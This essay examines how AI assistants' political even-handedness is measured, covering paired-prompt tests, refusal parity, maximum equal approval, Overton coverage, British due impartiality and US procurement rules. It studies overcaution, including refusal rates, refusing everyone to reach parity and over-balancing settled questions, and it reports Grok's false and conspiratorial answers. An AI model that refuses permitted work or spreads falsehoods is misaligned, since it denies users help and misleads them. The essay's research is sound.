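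Claude Sonnet 4.5 was surely right about the first kind. A user who asks for an essay and is told that opinions differ has not been helped, and people complain about this treatment. The second kind is harder to judge, because the evidence for two positions is sometimes unequal and an honest writer cannot always argue both equally well. Llama 4's 66% therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge interprets "similarly helpful". The ranking is more reliable than the individual scores. Across the six models, the two judges' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86.

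### Claude models in 2026

Anthropic still runs the test on its new models and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, reports that the model scored within about a percentage point of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on even-handedness and refused 4.7% of the prompts, the lowest rate of the three. Anthropic had also changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, which slightly shifted the older models' scores, so small differences between cards mean little.

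In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mainly on persuasive essays and other requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 was more likely to give one side a fuller answer or to attach disclaimers to only one side. This supports the debating student's complaint, which Anthropic had the most reason to deny. Opus 5 also refused less often. In Anthropic's consumer app, it acknowledged opposing perspectives 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8.

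The highest score came in September 2026, when Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5. Failures fell from about 69 to about 23 of the test's 1,350 pairs, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests to convince the user of a position and requests for humorous stories that argue for one. The score has little room left to rise, so the test will be less useful for telling future Claude models apart.

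These results are for Claude only, with a Claude model as judge. At other companies, results for one model do not carry over to the next. Grok 4 was near the top in November 2025, but the later Grok 4.3 did badly when Phan and colleagues tested it for equal help. Every prompt in the Paired Prompts evaluation is a single short request about American politics, so an assistant could pass the evaluation and still treat the two sides differently over a long conversation or in another country.

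### Meta's claim about Llama 4

Meta had claimed refusal parity seven months before Anthropic's test. In *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), Meta wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that "unequal response refusals" were below 1%. The announcement did not include the prompts or explain how Meta counted unequal refusals.

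The 9% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for Llama 4 Maverick does not necessarily contradict Meta's result, because the two companies used different prompts. Meta described its prompts as debated questions, whereas Anthropic also asked for essays, stories and jokes, and a model may answer a question about abortion but decline to write a polemic about it. Still, the same family of models looked almost perfectly balanced in its developer's test and came last in a competitor's, so equal refusal on one set of prompts is weak evidence of equal help in general.

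Critics questioned both Meta's motives and its method. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change an overture to the Trump administration. That criticism does not show whether the refusals were equal, since a developer can act fairly in order to please a government. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the goal of refusing less, because he considers refusals an important part of making a model usable for many people. His objection raises a problem for comparing refusals, because a model that refuses very little will look balanced almost automatically.

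The reason is arithmetical. Let a and b be the shares of requests that a model refuses from each side, with equally many requests from both, and let r be the overall refusal rate, (a + b)/2. Then

|a − b| ≤ 2 × min(r, 1 − r).

Even if every refusal were on the same side, Llama 3.3's overall refusal rate of 7% would limit the gap between the sides to 14 percentage points, and a rate of 2% would limit it to 4. The limit also shrinks as the refusal rate approaches 100%. A model that refuses 98% of political requests can have a gap of at most 4 points, and one that refuses everything has no gap.

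A model that refuses every request therefore achieves perfect parity but helps nobody. Anthropic's three options do not clearly exclude this, since two refusals are "similarly helpful" in that neither helps, although Anthropic says it wants models to engage with both prompts. Publishing the refusal rate beside the even-handedness score, as Anthropic does, is a good way to expose the problem. The helpfulness score of Phan and colleagues also guards against it.

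### One rule and unequal rates

A more serious objection is that a fair rule can produce unequal refusals. Suppose an assistant must not invent quotations from real politicians. It receives 1,000 political requests from supporters of party A and 1,000 from supporters of party B. A's supporters ask for an invented quotation in 100 of their requests, and B's supporters do so in 40. The numbers are made up, and either party could be A.

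An assistant that applies the rule perfectly refuses 10% of A's requests and 4% of B's. A's supporters can truthfully say that it refuses them two and a half times as often. If the developer responds by forcing the two rates to be equal, the assistant has to make mistakes on purpose:

| Refusal rate for both sides | Harmless requests refused | Rule-breaking requests granted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
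| 0% | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 4% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 7% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 100% | 1,860 | 0 | 1,860 |

If the assistant refuses both groups at the same rate, anywhere between 4% and 10%, it makes at least 60 mistakes. The developer can only choose between refusing harmless requests from B's supporters and giving A's supporters their invented quotations. The mistakes are also unfair to individuals, since the assistant refuses a B supporter's harmless request because of what A's supporters asked for.

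Something like this has happened in social media moderation. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, published in Nature in October 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as accounts that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press. People cite this sort of gap as proof of bias, but Reason cited the study against such a charge by J. D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president.

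But the users of Trump hashtags had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A platform that suspended people for spreading misinformation, regardless of their politics, would have suspended more of them. The press release from MIT Sloan (2024) therefore concludes that the asymmetry is not evidence of biased policies. The finding shows that a neutral policy could have produced the gap, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral or that Twitter applied it fairly.

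Refusal parity can survive this objection if its defenders keep to the definition, which compares matched requests rather than everything each side asks. The assistant in the example refuses to invent quotations from either A's leader or B's. It treats every matched pair alike, and the totals are unequal because one side asked for inventions more often. Paired prompts have an advantage here over records of real use, because the tester sends the same number of each request. An audit of real conversations that only compared refusal rates by party would make the mistake that Mosleh and colleagues warn about.

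However, somebody has to decide which requests match, which requires some of the judgement that refusal parity was supposed to avoid. A speech for higher taxes and a speech for lower taxes are an easy pair. An essay arguing that a particular election was stolen is harder to match. Its counterpart could be an essay arguing that the same election was fair, or one arguing that the other party stole a different election. If the evidence supports only one of the essays in a pair, unequal treatment may be correct. Requests from extremist movements raise the same problem more acutely.

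### Whether the rule itself is slanted

People who feel that an assistant is against them will often reply that the rule was biased from the start. This is a serious objection, since a rule can use neutral words and still protect one side. In the Oversight Board's study, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarch. If a developer applied the rule "follow local law on criticism of leaders" to every country, it would shield only the rulers who punish their critics. The developer could defend the resulting gap with the argument from the previous example, that one group of requests broke the rule more often.

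Paired prompts reveal some slanted rules. For example, swapping the groups in a request can show that an assistant refuses to insult immigrants as a group but will insult landlords. Paired prompts can't test a rule against something that only one side wants to do, because there is no matching request to send, so people have to argue about the rule itself.

The people who decide what counts as misinformation may lean one way, so a political difference in who shares it could reflect a slanted definition. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, which summarises results from Mosleh and colleagues, reports that Trump supporters still shared more links to untrustworthy sites when panels made up only of Republicans rated the sites. If a slanted definition had created the difference, it should have disappeared with those panels. The pattern also appeared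 in other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), relied on users of X instead of experts or researchers to rate posts. It used Community Notes, a feature through which users flag misleading posts. A flag counts only if users with a range of viewpoints agree on it. Even under this rule, users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. Users choose which posts to examine, so some selection bias may remain, but this result does not fit the charge that liberal fact-checkers produced the gap.

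Both studies are about posts on one subject, and neither shows that any AI company's refusal rules are fair. But they do suggest how a company could defend an unequal refusal rate. It could show a rule and a sample of the requests refused under it to a panel of Republicans and a panel of Democrats, and ask whether the requests break the rule. If both panels say yes, the unequal rate is probably not the result of biased enforcement. If they also accept a version of the rule with the parties swapped, critics have much less reason to object.

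## The case for giving each view a fair hearing

Panels of Republicans and Democrats could judge an assistant's answers as well as its rules, and viewpoint balance relies on that kind of judgement. Suppose a user asks what the abortion debate is about. The answer passes if people who want abortion to be legal and people who want it banned would each accept the description of their own position, even if they reject the other side's position.

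John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this standard. He thought people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", because someone who has heard only a weak version of the other side's case can't tell whether their own would survive a good one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mill's phrase in defence of its own definition of neutrality. Jokes don't give readers that stronger version. A savage joke about gun owners doesn't explain why anyone owns a gun, even if it is paired with an equally savage one about gun-control campaigners.

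Wikipedia has long applied a version of the standard. Its neutrality policy treats fairness as an empirical question of whether editors can write an article that all the major participants in a dispute agree presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from that policy. It also mentions the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's view so well that listeners think the speaker holds it.

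Stray, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, considers and rejects two simpler goals. The first is an assistant that changes nobody's mind. He describes an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train that effect away, but the resulting assistant would have to withhold any argument good enough to change a vote. This goal is neutrality of effect again, and the objection to it here is more practical than Rawls's. The second goal is an assistant that makes only true statements. Stray replies that a writer can mislead using only true statements, by leaving some out or choosing unrepresentative examples.

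Stray's positive argument is about trust. Mediators try to keep the confidence of both sides, because neither side will listen to them without it. Stray quotes one who describes the job as favouring everyone equally, which is different from favouring no one. Stray and colleagues similarly argue that one source of information that everybody trusts is better than several that rival groups trust separately. They don't claim that every assistant should work this way, and they accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy.

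### Maximum equal approval

Stray's definition, which he calls maximum equal approval, turns the acceptance test into a calculation. For a given question, let s₁(y) be the average approval of response y among people on one side of the issue, and s₂(y) the average among people on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard every response that some other response beats, meaning that the other one raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. On the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The second step is to choose the response on the frontier with the smallest gap:

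y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P.

Some invented scores show why both steps matter.

| Response | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Fair summary of both cases | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Insults aimed at both sides | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The refusal and the insults have the smallest gaps in approval, but both sides prefer the summary to either of them, so neither is on the frontier. The essay is on the frontier because side 1 likes it best, but its gap is large, so the summary is the best choice. Maximum equal approval therefore rules out refusing everyone and insulting everyone, the two easiest ways of treating people alike, which are hard to exclude under refusal parity and symmetric provocation.

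If the frontier is continuous, and each side has some response that it likes better than the other side does, the frontier crosses the line s₁ = s₂ at exactly one point. Other measures of balance, such as the ratio of the two scores or the lower of the two, give the same point. In practice testers compare only a handful of responses, and different measures can then favor different ones. Suppose there are only two responses. The first scores 0.70 with side 1 and 0.60 with side 2, and the second scores 0.58 and 0.61. Minimizing the gap favors the second, although side 1's approval is twelve points lower than for the first and side 2's is only one point higher. Maximizing the lower score favors the first. Stray and colleagues tried the alternatives on their own data and found that the choice made little difference, but it might matter more to a developer who trained a model on the gap alone.

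### What 7,434 people thought of the answers

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each, they found a standard survey question that splits people into two sides. They then took ten prompts per issue from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones.

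Each of the 200 prompts got eight responses, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants in the United States each stated their position on four issues and rated one response per issue without knowing which model wrote it. The dataset is called PARETO.

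The table gives the average approval scores, with the two sides of each issue labelled conservative and liberal. The last column counts the issues on which each kind of response had maximum equal approval.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
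| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 points on average. The gap could have been larger if one side had distrusted AI more or thought the model had picked weak arguments for its position. Compared with GPT's default answers, approval of the balanced ones was 8 points higher among conservatives and 3 points lower among liberals. Only GPT wrote balanced answers, so the study can't show whether another model would have done as well.

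People's approval of a balanced answer was also only about 6 points lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side, and Stray and colleagues conclude that partisans might be willing to use a balanced assistant. Approval fell much further on some issues, by 26 points among conservatives on abortion and by 14 points among liberals on moving police funding to social services.

The default answers from four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's were the exception, with an average gap of 1 point, but they reached the frontier on only one issue. On the others, other responses pleased both sides more. Grok's average gap was small because its answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these leans cancelled out.

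Stray and colleagues converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "neither" to 0.5 and "agree" to 0.75, so a score of 0.68 means mild approval, not that 68% of people approved. They report that every issue had a kind of response that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. Because each response had only about 19 raters, the scores for kinds of response, averaged over ten prompts, are much more reliable than the scores for single responses.

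In 2025 Stray wanted to ask whether an answer fairly represented a person's view among others, and he warned that this was different from asking whether it was the text they wanted. The survey's main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Participants also rated fairness, bias and the inclusion of their own view, and the answers were so closely correlated that using a different question hardly changed the frontier. However, people thought an argument for their own side was about as fair as a balanced account. Their fairness ratings dropped by no more than 2 points when an answer moved from taking their side to covering both. This is a good reason to ask both sides, since neither can be relied on to notice that the other is missing.

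Participants rated 42% of the balanced answers very favourably and 4% very unfavourably, whereas they rated 14% of the one-sided answers very unfavourably. But people who disliked a balanced answer were more likely to complain that it invented a second side. One wrote that on school vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin". Approval was also lower when the prompt was politically charged, as real users' questions often are.

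### Counting the views instead

A different way to measure a fair hearing is to count how many views an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of responses Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer in that window. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. If W is the set of distinct views on a question, then

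coverage = (number of views in W that the response represents) / (number of views in W).

Researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a pool of 60, of which 15 were political. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their view. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A model covered a view if that group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4.

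On gun control, the algorithm found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.33. About 61% of participants held one of those views and 5% held the other, so weighting views by popularity raised the score to 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six. Over all 60 questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, and the best answers of all eight combined reached only 0.69.

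The models in that study date from early 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer ones on the political questions, using an automated judge to predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 0.33, close to o4-mini's 0.36. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. The judge had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10 in an earlier check, so small differences are not meaningful.

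Models with better coverage may seem less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage with another study's ratings of their partisan slant, and found that models with better coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (r = −0.41). A bland centrist answer may offend nobody while leaving out most people's views. But with only seven models, this correlation could easily be chance.

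If a measure only counts views, an answer can score better by adding more of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold or regard as defensible. If people hold six views and an answer lists those six plus four that nobody holds or regards as defensible, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.6. Stray and colleagues also object that adding a view always improves an Overton score. Under their own definition, adding a view can make an answer worse by annoying another group or making the answer too long to read. Their objection is slightly unfair to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, because that team's score depends on how well people feel represented, and a group whose view comes seventh in a list of ten may not feel represented at all.

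A single neutral question is also an easy test for a model to pass. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered fewer views once the user's own belief was known. If so, an assistant is less likely to present the other side to users who have shared their beliefs, even though they most need to hear it.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

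Presenting several views is one of eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose for approximating neutrality. Four of them apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | It can confuse users or hint at a view |
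| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can still sway readers |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and political topics alike | It ignores what individual users need |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own slant | It can reinforce that slant |
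| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different slants coexist | Users may face confusing contradictions |

Balancing viewpoints corresponds to reasonable pluralism. Offending every side equally is closer to uniform neutrality. Fisher and colleagues illustrate uniform neutrality with an assistant that expresses a similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Two equally rude answers would meet that condition, but they acknowledge that each answer might still be biased.

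Fisher and colleagues don't recommend one technique for everything. A question about where to vote needs a plain answer, and a harmful request may need a refusal. Some of the models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, balanced too much. They turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought an assistant should simply answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o graded the responses, and Fisher and colleagues say their choice of desired answers was subjective. Still, an assistant that treats the case against slavery as one perspective among several has plainly gone wrong, so a standard of balance needs some way of deciding when to present several views.

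### "Due" impartiality in British broadcasting

British broadcasters have worked under such a standard for decades. Parliament requires "due impartiality", and the regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. On major controversies, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight, and they must not misrepresent views or facts. Broadcasters needn't give every view equal time or include every argument. In *Ofcom letter to the Daily Telegraph regarding due impartiality*, Walsh (2023), an Ofcom director, wrote to correct what she saw as misunderstandings and said that the requirement does not mean "strictly impartial" or "neutral".

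Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) say that a programme need not always carry an opposing view that conflicts with established fact. For example, Ofcom treats the scientific principles behind man-made global warming as broadly settled. It tells broadcasters to consider whether established parties or significant scientific institutions still dispute a matter. But a matter can remain controversial even if most of a channel's audience agrees about it, and a presenter cannot satisfy the impartiality rule by mentioning the other side only to dismiss it. An assistant could easily do the same by giving the opposing view one sentence and then rebutting it in three.

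The British rule is more flexible than a formula, so it suits the range of tasks people give an assistant. Ofcom expects less of a historical drama than of a serious documentary on a current controversy, though it says that even comedy may sometimes need due impartiality. A developer could likewise require less balance in a limerick than in a briefing on a referendum.

Two features of the rule are harder to apply to an AI assistant. A broadcaster can sometimes achieve balance across a series of linked programmes, but an assistant's user may ask about immigration once and never return. British broadcasters also answer to a regulator who decides disputed cases and publishes the decisions, whereas a developer that applied "due weight" to its own product would be judging its own compliance. Maximum equal approval helps with this second problem because outsiders can repeat the survey. It doesn't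 require equal space either, since an answer could spend twice as many words on one side if both sides approved of it equally.

### Approval is not truth

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Suppose an accurate crime figure embarrasses one side. An answer that includes the figure gets an approval score of 0.80 from the side it helps and 0.50 from the side it hurts, while an answer that omits it gets 0.68 from both. Under maximum equal approval, the assistant should omit the figure. The method also can't correct a mistake that both sides share, because nobody will rate the answer lower for it.

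Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values, and that even disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to believe. They also expect the method to encourage accuracy, since people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They cite research suggesting that partisan motives help crowdsourced fact-checking. In the example, the side that the crime figure helps would resent its omission, and its approval falls by 12 points. This discourages the omission, but not enough to change the result.

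Their study can't settle the matter, because they deliberately chose issues about values. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing, and left the effect on accuracy to future work. Their evidence for maximum equal approval therefore covers only questions like abortion and the minimum wage. On factual questions, viewpoint balance risks false balance, which presents a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if the evidence for each were equally strong.

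### Deciding what the sides are

Asking both sides requires first deciding who the sides are. Stray and colleagues assumed two sides per issue, which simplifies the calculations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' algorithm found an average of 9.6 distinct views on the political questions, and 19 on firing government workers. Some of these groups were tiny and their boundaries overlapped, so the exact numbers mean little, but assuming only two sides is evidently a simplification.

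Stray and colleagues propose choosing which views to represent by how many people hold them, regardless of how plausible the views are. A method called proportionally representative clustering picks k positions to stand for n people, and guarantees representation to any group of like-minded people with at least n/k members. With 1,000 people and four positions, any such group of at least 250 would qualify. Stray argues that fairness rests on the equal dignity of the people who disagree, and doesn't require their ideas to be equally good.

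The proposal is principled, but it leaves out many people. Stray thinks it practical to consider perhaps three to five groups. With five, a view held by 15% of the public has no guarantee of a hearing. Someone must also choose which population to count, since a view that is marginal in the United States may be the government's position elsewhere. Deciding whether an extremist movement counts as a side is harder still, and a rule based only on numbers would include it once it had enough members. Stray and colleagues accept some exceptions, such as imminent incitement to violence.

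Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the advantage of the stronger one, much as Montefiore's neutral father lets the older child win. Stray and colleagues answer that their measure helps minorities by counting a small group's approval as heavily as a large group's, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The first answer works only for a group that already counts as a side, and does not help poor people who are divided between both sides. The other two are more convincing, at least for an assistant that hopes to keep users from every party.

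## The case for putting accuracy first

An assistant that aims for maximum equal approval can have reason to leave an accurate crime figure out of an answer because the figure embarrasses one side. An assistant that puts accuracy first includes the figure if it is relevant, and would include an equally relevant figure that embarrassed the other side.

Someone who asks whether crime rose last year usually wants a factual answer, and that answer should be the same for a conservative and a liberal, even if it pleases only one of them. This is fair in the same way that counting every ballot by the same rules is fair to the party that loses. The assistant should apply one standard of evidence to both sides, without aiming for a fixed number of answers that favour each.

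A balanced answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" claims that xAI could use to train Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that many of the replies were false, including one that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. If an assistant gave one paragraph to this claim and one to the evidence against it, a reader who knew nothing about vaccines would reasonably conclude that doctors were divided. This is false balance, and it also rewards people who make up claims, because each new claim would get half of an answer.

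An assistant that puts accuracy first can still express uncertainty, and when good studies conflict, it should say so. But its doubt has to come from the evidence, and the number of people who reject a finding is not evidence against it. One way to test for a double standard is to show the assistant two studies with identical methods and opposite results, and see whether it finds flaws only in the one that helps conservatives.

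### Being right, erring evenly and correcting evenly

An assistant can be right about most claims, make mistakes equally often about each side's claims, or correct each side equally often. It can have one of these properties without the others, though people tend to confuse them.

Suppose an assistant checks 100 claims from party A, of which 40 are false, and 100 from party B, of which 20 are false. The table compares four invented assistants.

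| Assistant | Corrections of A | Corrections of B | Mistakes about A | Mistakes about B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient to B | 40 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 96% |
| Errs evenly | 42 | 26 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Corrects evenly | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 90% |

An assistant can score high on accuracy and still be biased. The assistant that is lenient toward B lets eight of B's false claims pass and makes no other mistakes. It is right more often than the one that errs evenly, but all its mistakes help B.

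The assistant that corrects evenly lets ten of A's false claims pass and wrongly corrects ten of B's true ones. All twenty mistakes help A, even though ten concern each party, so a tester has to count the two kinds of mistake separately. The assistant that errs evenly passes 10% of each party's false claims and wrongly corrects 10% of each party's true ones. The assistant that corrects evenly passes 25% of A's false claims and none of B's, and wrongly corrects 12.5% of B's true claims and none of A's.

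An assistant that puts accuracy first should be right, and any errors it still makes should be spread evenly across the political sides. It should correct each side equally often only if the sides are wrong equally often, just as a fair rule can lead it to refuse one side's requests more often than another's.

### What the US government requires of vendors

Companies that sell language models to the US government have to promise both truth and neutrality. The requirement comes from the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), numbered 14319, which Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles:

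- Truth-seeking: models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit an ideological dogma. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

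The order's examples of bias violate different definitions of even-handedness. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, which is a failure of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of other races, which is a failure of refusal parity.

Vought (2025), who directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, is usually cited as M-26-04. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. None of these has to include a test of political bias.

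An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the system prompt, the vendor's results on paired prompts about politics, and scores on ambiguous rather than straightforward questions. Vendors who resell another company's model may have to disclose how they changed it. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The obvious weakness is that vendors assess their own work. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation, which an earlier memorandum on buying AI required. She adds that the summary documents have no minimum level of detail, that users' complaints usually go only to the vendor, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok, whose use the administration kept expanding after her organisation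 and others had sent the budget office examples of its conspiratorial answers, including scepticism about the Holocaust death toll.

Hickok's organisation has lobbied for independent evaluation for years, but the objection is sound. Vendors' own tests can still be useful if outsiders can repeat them, as they can with Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation. M-26-04 doesn't require vendors to publish their prompts or results.

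### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and three large buyers have since taken different approaches.

In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that includes both principles. Contractors must test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. The department can withhold payment if they don't fix a problem. Contractors run the tests themselves, although the clause refers to test suites that the government defines or approves.

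The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many other agencies, began with similar language and then dropped most of it. The draft clause it circulated in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained both principles and named DEI. Industry objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition whose members said that contractors who merely operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

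The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on building in partisan judgments has been dropped. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. The government also keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". That meets part of Hickok's objection, though the government doesn't have to run the tests.

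The Pentagon has kept both the truth and neutrality principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives contracting staff template language to require and enforce them. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. A company may therefore sign a Pentagon contract that requires both and a GSA contract that mostly requires reasonable efforts at truth.

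### When truth and neutrality seem to conflict

Neither the executive order nor M-26-04 ranks the two principles. M-26-04 comes closest in a footnote, which describes truth-seeking as likely to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The footnote doesn't help decide which principle should come first for a chatbot that answers questions about immigration.

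A close reading of the order resolves most apparent conflicts. It forbids manipulating answers and intentionally building in partisan judgments. Reporting an accurate finding does neither, even if the finding hurts one party. In Rawls's terms, the order mainly requires neutrality of aim.

The Department of Energy's clause is stricter. A model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. If supporters of one party believed more false things about vaccines, accurate answers would systematically disfavour that party's viewpoint, and a contractor who obeyed the truth-seeking half of the clause would break the other half. A sensible official would read the clause as banning only slant that the evidence doesn't explain, but it doesn't include that exception.

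An assistant can usually be both accurate and neutral by separating the factual part of a question from the value judgments. It should answer the factual part from the evidence, use neutral wording, and not take sides on the value judgments. If a user asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the assistant should report what the studies found and how far they disagree. It shouldn't tell the user whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others.

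This division is harder to apply where the order itself takes a position. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is partly an empirical question. An assistant that left out relevant research because it used one of those terms would violate the truth-seeking principle to satisfy the neutrality principle. M-26-04 makes that conflict less likely because it omits the reference to DEI when it restates the neutrality principle.

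If a real conflict remains, the order itself gives a reason to put truth first. It lets vendors disclose a model's ideological judgments, for instance by publishing the system prompt, but it offers no such option for falsehoods. Publishing an instruction to give a wrong answer would not make the answer truthful.

### Has the left or the right been more violent?

A dispute in June 2025 shows how much an accurate answer can depend on definitions. After an account on X posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed, a user asked Grok which side had been more violent since 2016. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reports that Grok said right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Grok added that left-wing violence was rising but often targeted property, and that definitions varied. Musk called the answer a "major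 fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of repeating the traditional media, and wrote that he was working on it.

When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it mostly disagreed, giving figures of 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

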